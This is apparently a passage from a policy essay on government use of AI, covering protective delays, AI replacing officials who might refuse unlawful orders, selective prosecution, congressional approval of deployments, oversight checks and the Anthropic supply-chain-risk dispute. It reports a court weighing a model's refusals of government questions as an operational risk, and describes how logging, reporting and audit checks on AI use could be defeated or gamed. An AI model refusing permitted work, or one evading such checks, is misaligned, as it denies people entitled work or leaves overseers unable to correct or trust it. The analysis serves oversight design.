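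Appointing more adjudicators is the most direct remedy, but governments often do the opposite. QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026) reports that the Commission has to cut its budget by about 11% while its workload grows. In the US, only Congress can add federal judges, and its last broad expansion was in 1990. Shah and Levy suggest letting judges use AI more, sending simple cases to lower courts, or even creating a new court that sorts the simplest cases mostly with AI. The AI in such a court would need the same tests as any other government AI.

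Small measures can be enough when combined. If early contact settled 10% of the imaginary court's 1,150 monthly cases, 1,035 would remain. A 4% increase in judges would let it close 1,040. The court would then keep up with new cases without charging a fee or turning anyone away, though it would still need another way to clear its backlog.

### Delays worth keeping

A government that wants faster decisions should ask what people can do with each waiting period before cutting it. A delay protects people if they can use it to answer an accusation, find a mistake or prepare for a loss, but it only harms them if their file is sitting unread.

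| Delay | What people can do with it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Six months before anyone opens a benefit claim | Nothing | Remove it |
| 21 days to answer a fraud accusation | Find payslips, get advice, correct an address | Keep it, however fast the system is |
| 14 days between an eviction order and the eviction | Appeal, or find somewhere to live | Keep it, with exceptions for danger |
| Three weeks for a signature on an approved claim | Nothing | Remove it |

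MiDAS treated ten days without an online answer as proof of fraud, which shows the risk of a short response period. A faster system doesn't justify a shorter period, because claimants still need time to notice the message, understand it and find documents. If an opponent files 200 pages instead of 20, the court should give the other side more time to respond.

Decisions that help people need different rules from decisions that hurt them. When a system approves a benefit in a minute, the agency can pay it the same day, because most mistakes can be corrected later. A decision to stop a benefit, deport someone or take a child into care should normally not take effect until the people affected have had a real chance to challenge it. If waiting is dangerous, as when someone has a violent partner, a judge can act at once and hold a full hearing within days.

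Protective delays also cost money. Suppose an agency decides to stop 10,000 benefits a year but keeps paying each one, at $30 a day, for 14 days after the decision. This costs $4.2 million a year. If 500 of the decisions are wrong and people get half of those corrected in time, the agency pays $16,800 for each wrongful loss it prevents. That may be worth it if people would otherwise lose their homes, but probably not if the average loss is a week's grocery money that the agency could repay later. The agency could get better value by phoning people during the 14 days so that more of the 500 respond.

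New rules need a similar pause. US law generally requires agencies to publish a rule at least 30 days before it takes effect, but exempts rules that lift a restriction. An agency that repeals a safety requirement can therefore make the repeal effective immediately, although workers who relied on the requirement may need the 30 days most. Congress could narrow the exemption to exclude repeals that remove someone's protection.

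## Checks on government power when AI replaces officials

Leaders have always needed officials, police and soldiers to carry out their orders, which limits their power. AI could do much of that work instead, so a government AI can pass every test described so far and still remove this limit.

### Officials who refuse, delay or report

O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, argues that the government's own staff do much to restrain a US president. Soldiers and civil servants have varied values, must obey the law themselves and lack many of the president's legal protections, so they have good reasons not to take part in a crime. None of these reasons applies to an AI system built only to obey, and every copy of it would act the same way. Forethought adds that large bureaucracies are slow, which makes it harder for a leader to impose their will on a country.

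South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on December 3, 2024, and sent troops to the National Assembly. According to Forethought, some commanders refused orders, which probably prevented a greater catastrophe. Their refusal gave lawmakers time to climb the fences, reach the chamber and vote unanimously to end martial law. Yoon complied within hours. If an AI system had controlled the doors and a fleet of drones, it might have sealed the building before lawmakers arrived.

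But some soldiers did obey, and broke windows to get into the building. Australian officials ran Robodebt for four years despite legal advice that averaging was unlawful. Officials also obstruct lawful orders. After the US Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954, many Southern officials delayed or defied the ruling for years.

Suppose an order needs the cooperation of 20 officials, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing if it is unlawful. There is an 88% chance that at least one refuses. If each also has a 1% chance of blocking a lawful order, about 18% of lawful orders would also be blocked. If all 20 follow one superior's decision, the chance that an unlawful order is refused drops from 88% to 10%. Nobody knows the real rates, because dramatic refusals make the news while unlawful orders that everyone obeys may never come to light.

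A well-tested AI could refuse unlawful orders more reliably than people do. But an official can privately reword an order until the AI accepts it, whereas a president who asks one general after another to carry out an unlawful order risks exposure.

A standard should still require some human cooperation when AI is used for force or detention. Forethought suggests requiring several people to authorise the use of autonomous weapons and capping the force that any one person can command. Police raids could similarly require approval from two officials in separate chains of command. This would preserve a human check where abuse does the most harm, without delaying benefit claims.

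### When a state can catch almost every offence

Legislatures set many penalties on the assumption that most offenders escape. If the fine for speeding is $500 and police catch 1 offence in 50, someone who drives slightly too fast twice a week pays about $1,040 a year on average. If cameras and AI catch every offence, the same driver pays $52,000. The legislature would have to cut the fine to $10 to keep the average cost the same.

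Near-total enforcement would solve more cases of fraud and burglary, and certain but mild penalties may be fairer than harsh ones for an unlucky few. But it would end the lax enforcement that makes outdated or badly drafted laws tolerable. Before an agency automates enforcement of a law, the legislature should review the penalty and decide whether it wants everyone to obey that law to the letter.

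The greater danger is that officials can detect nearly everyone's offences and then choose whom to prosecute. O'Keefe imagines a system that combines data the government already holds or can lawfully get, such as camera footage, mortgage applications and purchased data. The system identifies possible crimes, obtains warrants for more information and decides whether to recommend prosecution. A malicious government could use it to examine its opponents closely and ignore its allies.

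In a hypothetical region of a million adults, 300,000 have committed some offence, and prosecutors can handle 3,000 cases a year. An opposition movement there has 1,000 organisers, of whom 300 have committed an offence.

| | Police detect 1% of offenders | AI detects 95% of offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders detected | 3,000 | 285,000 |
| Organisers among them | 3 | 285 |
| Organisers prosecuted, if officials target them | 3 | 285 |
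| Everyone else prosecuted | 2,997 | 2,715 |

An organiser's risk of prosecution rises from 0.3% to 28.5%, while everyone else's falls slightly, so most people would notice nothing. All 285 organisers are guilty, so testing the system's accuracy would not reveal a problem either.

A court might not help, because a claim of selective prosecution is hard to win. Under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), defendants must produce some evidence that prosecutors spared similar people before they can get the government's files on the question. The agency should therefore keep a record of the 282,000 people whom the system detected and prosecutors left alone, along with the reasons. An outside body could then compare them with the people who were charged. (Such a record is itself a dangerous list, so it should be encrypted, with the key held outside the agency.)

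A stronger safeguard would be to choose cases at random within each level of seriousness. If officials picked 3,000 of the 285,000 this way, they would prosecute about three organisers. Prosecutors would lose some useful discretion, so they could depart from the random order if they recorded a reason and a judge approved it.

### A vote in Congress before deployment

Law-following AI would still leave loopholes, and Congress can't write a rule in advance for every choice that designers make. O'Keefe argues that Congress can more easily judge a particular system, much as the Senate questions a nominee for high office. If a few systems do most of a department's work, their design matters at least as much as who runs the department.

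The process would have seven steps:

1. Congress defines *protected use cases*, the areas where AI poses a serious risk to the constitutional order and later remedies are weak. Candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of the military at home.
2. It bans AI in these areas by default. The model is the Posse Comitatus Act, which bars regular military forces from domestic law enforcement without express authorisation.
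3. It permits some things in advance, such as narrow AI systems that are unlikely to displace many officials. It also permits development and testing, with a generous budget so that vendors take part even though Congress may reject the result.
4. The president submits a detailed proposal for one system. It covers the models and safeguards, the test results, who may use the system and for what, and how Congress can oversee it.
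5. Both houses negotiate changes and vote on an ordinary bill, which the president signs or Congress passes over a veto. The ban still applies to every other system.
6. The law lists permitted modifications. Security fixes and better interfaces could go ahead, while a riskier new use would need another vote. Congress could start with a small deployment and expand it later.
7. Officials who wilfully break the ban, and vendors who wilfully help them, face civil and criminal penalties.

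Congress would need its own experts for this. O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office (CAIRO), partly modelled on the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on new technologies until it lost its funding. CAIRO would have separate staff for the majority and minority parties, and some shared nonpartisan staff. They would check other people's evaluations, run some of their own and let members of Congress try prototypes. Some staff would have security clearances and secure computers for classified systems. O'Keefe thinks Congress shouldn't rely on an executive body such as CAISI. The White House's order that CAISI stop publishing its assessments supports that view.

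The proposal would not apply to most government AI. MiDAS and the disability tool would probably need no vote, because the candidate areas don't include benefits. The narrow scope is sensible because Congress could not examine thousands of systems, but it means the proposal can only supplement ordinary approval.

Agencies could try to avoid a vote by calling a system "narrow" or a deployment a "test". O'Keefe thinks drafting a definition of testing is manageable, but many federal AI uses are already classed as pilots, so calling a deployment a test would be an obvious way to avoid the vote. A deployment should count as a test only if its output never reaches anyone who can act on it, as in a shadow run.

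The penalties are weaker than they look. They resemble those in the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money Congress has not approved, and apparently nobody has ever been convicted under that Act. Prosecutors also work for the president, who can pardon federal crimes. The penalties may deter vendors more, because their businesses could outlast the administration and a later government could enforce civil penalties against them.

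### Gridlock, partisanship and lost capability

O'Keefe regards Congress's weakness as perhaps the most compelling objection to a default ban. Congress is unpopular, often deadlocked and short of technical knowledge. If it can't pass bills, a default ban becomes permanent. If a system would help police solve 400 more serious crimes a year, a 15-month wait for a vote leaves 500 unsolved.

O'Keefe replies that an automated executive without stronger oversight would be disastrous, and that Congress has made equally detailed decisions before. Early Congresses set the exact number of troops and their daily rations, and today's Congress is still closely involved in large defence purchases. Forethought points out that Congress has to pass military and intelligence bills every year, and that adding a provision to one of them is easier than passing a separate law. Development would continue while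 approval was pending, so an approved system could start quickly.

These replies show that Congress could do the job, but it might not. O'Keefe admits that new staff are unlikely to wake Congress from its "current slumber". Congress could bind itself to vote within 90 days of a complete submission, as it has done for some trade agreements. Such procedures usually let a simple majority decide in the Senate, where most bills effectively need 60 of 100 votes. That would reduce gridlock, but a president whose party controlled both houses could get a system approved even if every opposition member voted against it.

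Expiry dates would limit this danger, because a system would stop unless Congress approved it again. Without an expiry date, Congress could withdraw an approval only by passing another law, which the president could veto, and opponents would then need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. A reasonable compromise would let a simple majority approve a system for two years, so that a newly elected House decides on renewal, and require the ordinary procedure for anything longer.

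Forethought also takes lost capability seriously, since protecting a democracy achieves little if the country then loses to a foreign rival. It prefers safeguards that don't significantly slow adoption. A mandatory vote would, which is a good reason to keep the list of protected uses short. But the delay seems worth it for systems that choose whom to investigate or prosecute, because a government that uses such a system against its opponents may also be able to stop voters from voting it out.

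### Six other checks and how they could fail

Someone can defeat each of the following checks, usually without breaking a law, so an agency that adopts one should also decide how outsiders would find out if the check stopped working.

| Check | Who could defeat it | How that would show |
|---|---|---|
| Full logs of AI use | Officials who use personal accounts or switch logging off | The vendor bills for more requests than the log contains |
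| Automatic reports to an oversight body | Whoever sets the trigger, by reporting almost nothing or almost everything | Planted test orders don't reach the body, or reviewers fall months behind |
| Whistleblower protection | Managers who punish staff, or leave nobody with access | Disclosures stop while AI use grows |
| Several independent suppliers | An agency that gives all sensitive work to the most compliant one | Contracts move soon after a refusal |
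| Expiry dates | Legislators who renew by habit | Renewals without new test results |
| AI tools for courts and legislatures | An executive that controls the tools, data or budget | A tool from another vendor finds problems that the official one missed |

The number of people needed to read automatic reports depends heavily on what triggers a report. More than 3.4 million people across government were using AI through a set of federal purchasing deals in May 2026, according to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*. If each made ten requests a day and one request in 100,000 triggered a report, the oversight body would receive 340 reports a day. At half an hour each, about 21 people could read them. If one request in 1,000 triggered a report, the body would need more than 2,000 people. The body should choose the trigger itself and regularly plant unlawful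 orders to measure how many are reported.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a log leaves out, such as the purpose of an order. Forethought wants staff in national security agencies to be able to speak to Congress. But if an agency replaces 500 analysts with a system that five people run, it loses most of its potential witnesses, and the remaining five are easy to identify. The law should protect the vendor's engineers too, and guarantee that some staff outside the project can see how officials use the system.

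AI could also make oversight easier. Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they write out their reasoning and leave records that other AI systems can search. A committee could use AI to search a million decisions for a pattern that no human team would find, though its experts would still need to run the honest-reasons test on a sample of cases. Courts and legislatures need their own copies of the data, because an agency that chooses which files to supply can hide the pattern.

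### What happens to the records

US practice is far from full logging. On August 21, 2026, the National Archives, which oversees federal record-keeping, published *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, which explains how existing law applies to AI. Using an AI platform does not automatically create a federal record. Whether a prompt or answer becomes one depends on circumstances, such as whether officials relied on it in a decision, shared it with colleagues or saved it in an agency system. Each agency is mainly responsible for deciding.

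An official who wants to repeal a safety rule might ask a chatbot for a justification, reject nine answers that mention the lives it saves, and paste the tenth into a draft. The nine rejected answers are probably not records if the official never used or shared them. The tenth answer probably is a record, but the agency may be able to destroy it as an "intermediary" record once it has created the final document. The public would then see the justification and never learn about the other nine answers.

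The Archives has a reasonable argument for this approach. Officials have long been free to throw away rough notes, and keeping every request to shorten an email would cost money and make important records harder to find. The guidance also only interprets a statute that Congress wrote long before chatbots existed. But asking AI for legal reasons or for a recommendation about a person is much closer to consulting an adviser than to writing a rough note. *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (Ramzanali and Mullins, 2026) warns that agencies that fail to create records of their AI use shield their decisions from oversight.

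The U.S. Army has already adopted a stricter rule. Its *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025) directs the owners of AI systems to retain all user interactions, including prompts and AI-generated content, as official records. This suggests that broad logging is workable, although the instruction alone doesn't show that everyone follows it.

Records that only the vendor holds are especially hard to obtain. National Law Review's *Are ChatGPT Records Subject to FOIA?* explains that the Freedom of Information Act generally doesn't require an agency to obtain material held only by a private company. No federal appeals court has yet ruled on chatbot histories. Forethought notes that government contracts often forbid the vendor to keep any data. If logging is also switched off, there may be no copy anywhere. For any system that affects individuals, the contract should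 require the vendor to give the agency a complete log before deleting its own copy.

Even a complete log doesn't help an auditor who can't get it. GAO's *DOGE Data Protection* (2026), published on September 29, reports on an 18-month audit of six agencies. GAO tried to determine which computer systems the teams from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) could use and whether they followed security rules. Four agencies reported that the teams had access to more than 23 systems but didn't supply enough information to establish the extent of that access. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not say which systems the teams could use.

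Three agencies cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information as reasons for withholding it, according to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*. The general counsel of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration doubted that GAO could audit the agency at the request of a committee's senior minority member. GAO rejected these arguments and said it had routinely obtained and protected such information before. Two agencies said they had found no security incidents, but GAO could not check this because they didn't give it access to the systems that track incidents and user activity, MeriTalk reported.

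The audit shows how an agency can frustrate an auditor who has to ask for each record. The audit concerned people's access to data, not AI, and found no proof that anyone misused the data. A month earlier, GAO had reported that the president's office and 10 of 25 agencies did not supply everything it requested about DOGE staff's ethics training and financial disclosures in time for its review, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Says Missing Records Obscure DOGE Ethics, Disclosure Compliance*.

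High-impact systems should automatically send a copy of their logs to a body outside the executive branch, with personal data encrypted until an auditor needs it. If an agency cuts the connection, that body will know the same day, and the system's approval should lapse within a fixed time, perhaps a week, unless the connection resumes. Because the agency would have to argue for secrecy while its system was switched off, it would have a strong reason to settle the dispute quickly.

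### Should suppliers be a check?

The US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's AI model Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to designate the company a supply chain risk, and it formally did so on March 3. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred its other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

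The government used two statutes, and courts have ruled in opposite ways on them. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim". The court found the supply chain risk designation invalid under a military procurement statute and an unconstitutional punishment for the company's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

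On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk under that statute without any hostile intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court gave weight to two pieces of evidence: researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had described a possible military operation as a breach of its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found this fear reasonable. The dissenting judge thought the statute required malicious intent.

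Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the second statute stands until a court changes the result.

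The case against letting suppliers restrain the government is partly democratic. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, it also argues that a vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage. This argument would apply equally to a company with bad motives, because a vendor that can stop surveillance of protesters can also stop an investigation of its own business.

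Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a designation. They also objected that the department had announced its conclusion first and supplied the reasons later, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Suppliers know their models better than anyone in government does, and they can object publicly when officials can't.

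A supplier's refusal is a weak barrier because the government can turn to another supplier. If five companies could each do a job, and each had an independent 60% chance of refusing an abusive use, all five would refuse only about 8% of the time. Having several suppliers keeps the government from depending on one company, but it also makes it easier to find one that will agree. A supplier whose contract forbids it to keep data may also never learn what officials are doing.

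A supplier that publicly refuses can still alert people with more authority. Forethought says the Anthropic dispute put autonomous weapons and surveillance on Congress's agenda. A company can play this useful role without any control over military operations.

Rules should distinguish a supplier's refusal to sell an AI system from interference after the sale. A supplier should be free to state its limits before signing, publish them and decline the contract, and the government should be free to buy from someone else. Losing the contract is a normal consequence of disagreement. Barring contractors from using the supplier's products goes further and should require evidence of a threat that changing suppliers can't remove. Once an agency relies on a system, the supplier alone shouldn't be able to disable it during an operation. Both sides should agree in advance which tasks the system will refuse,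 test those refusals and send any dispute to a judge or another independent body.

The appeals court's ruling also creates a problem for law-following AI. If a model's refusals can help justify a supply chain risk designation, a vendor has a reason to build a model that never refuses, even when an order is illegal. As far as published accounts show, the refusals in this case were not about unlawful orders, so a court might treat refusals of unlawful orders differently. Congress could remove the doubt by requiring models in certain government uses to refuse unlawful orders and by stating that a refusal the law requires is not a supply chain risk.
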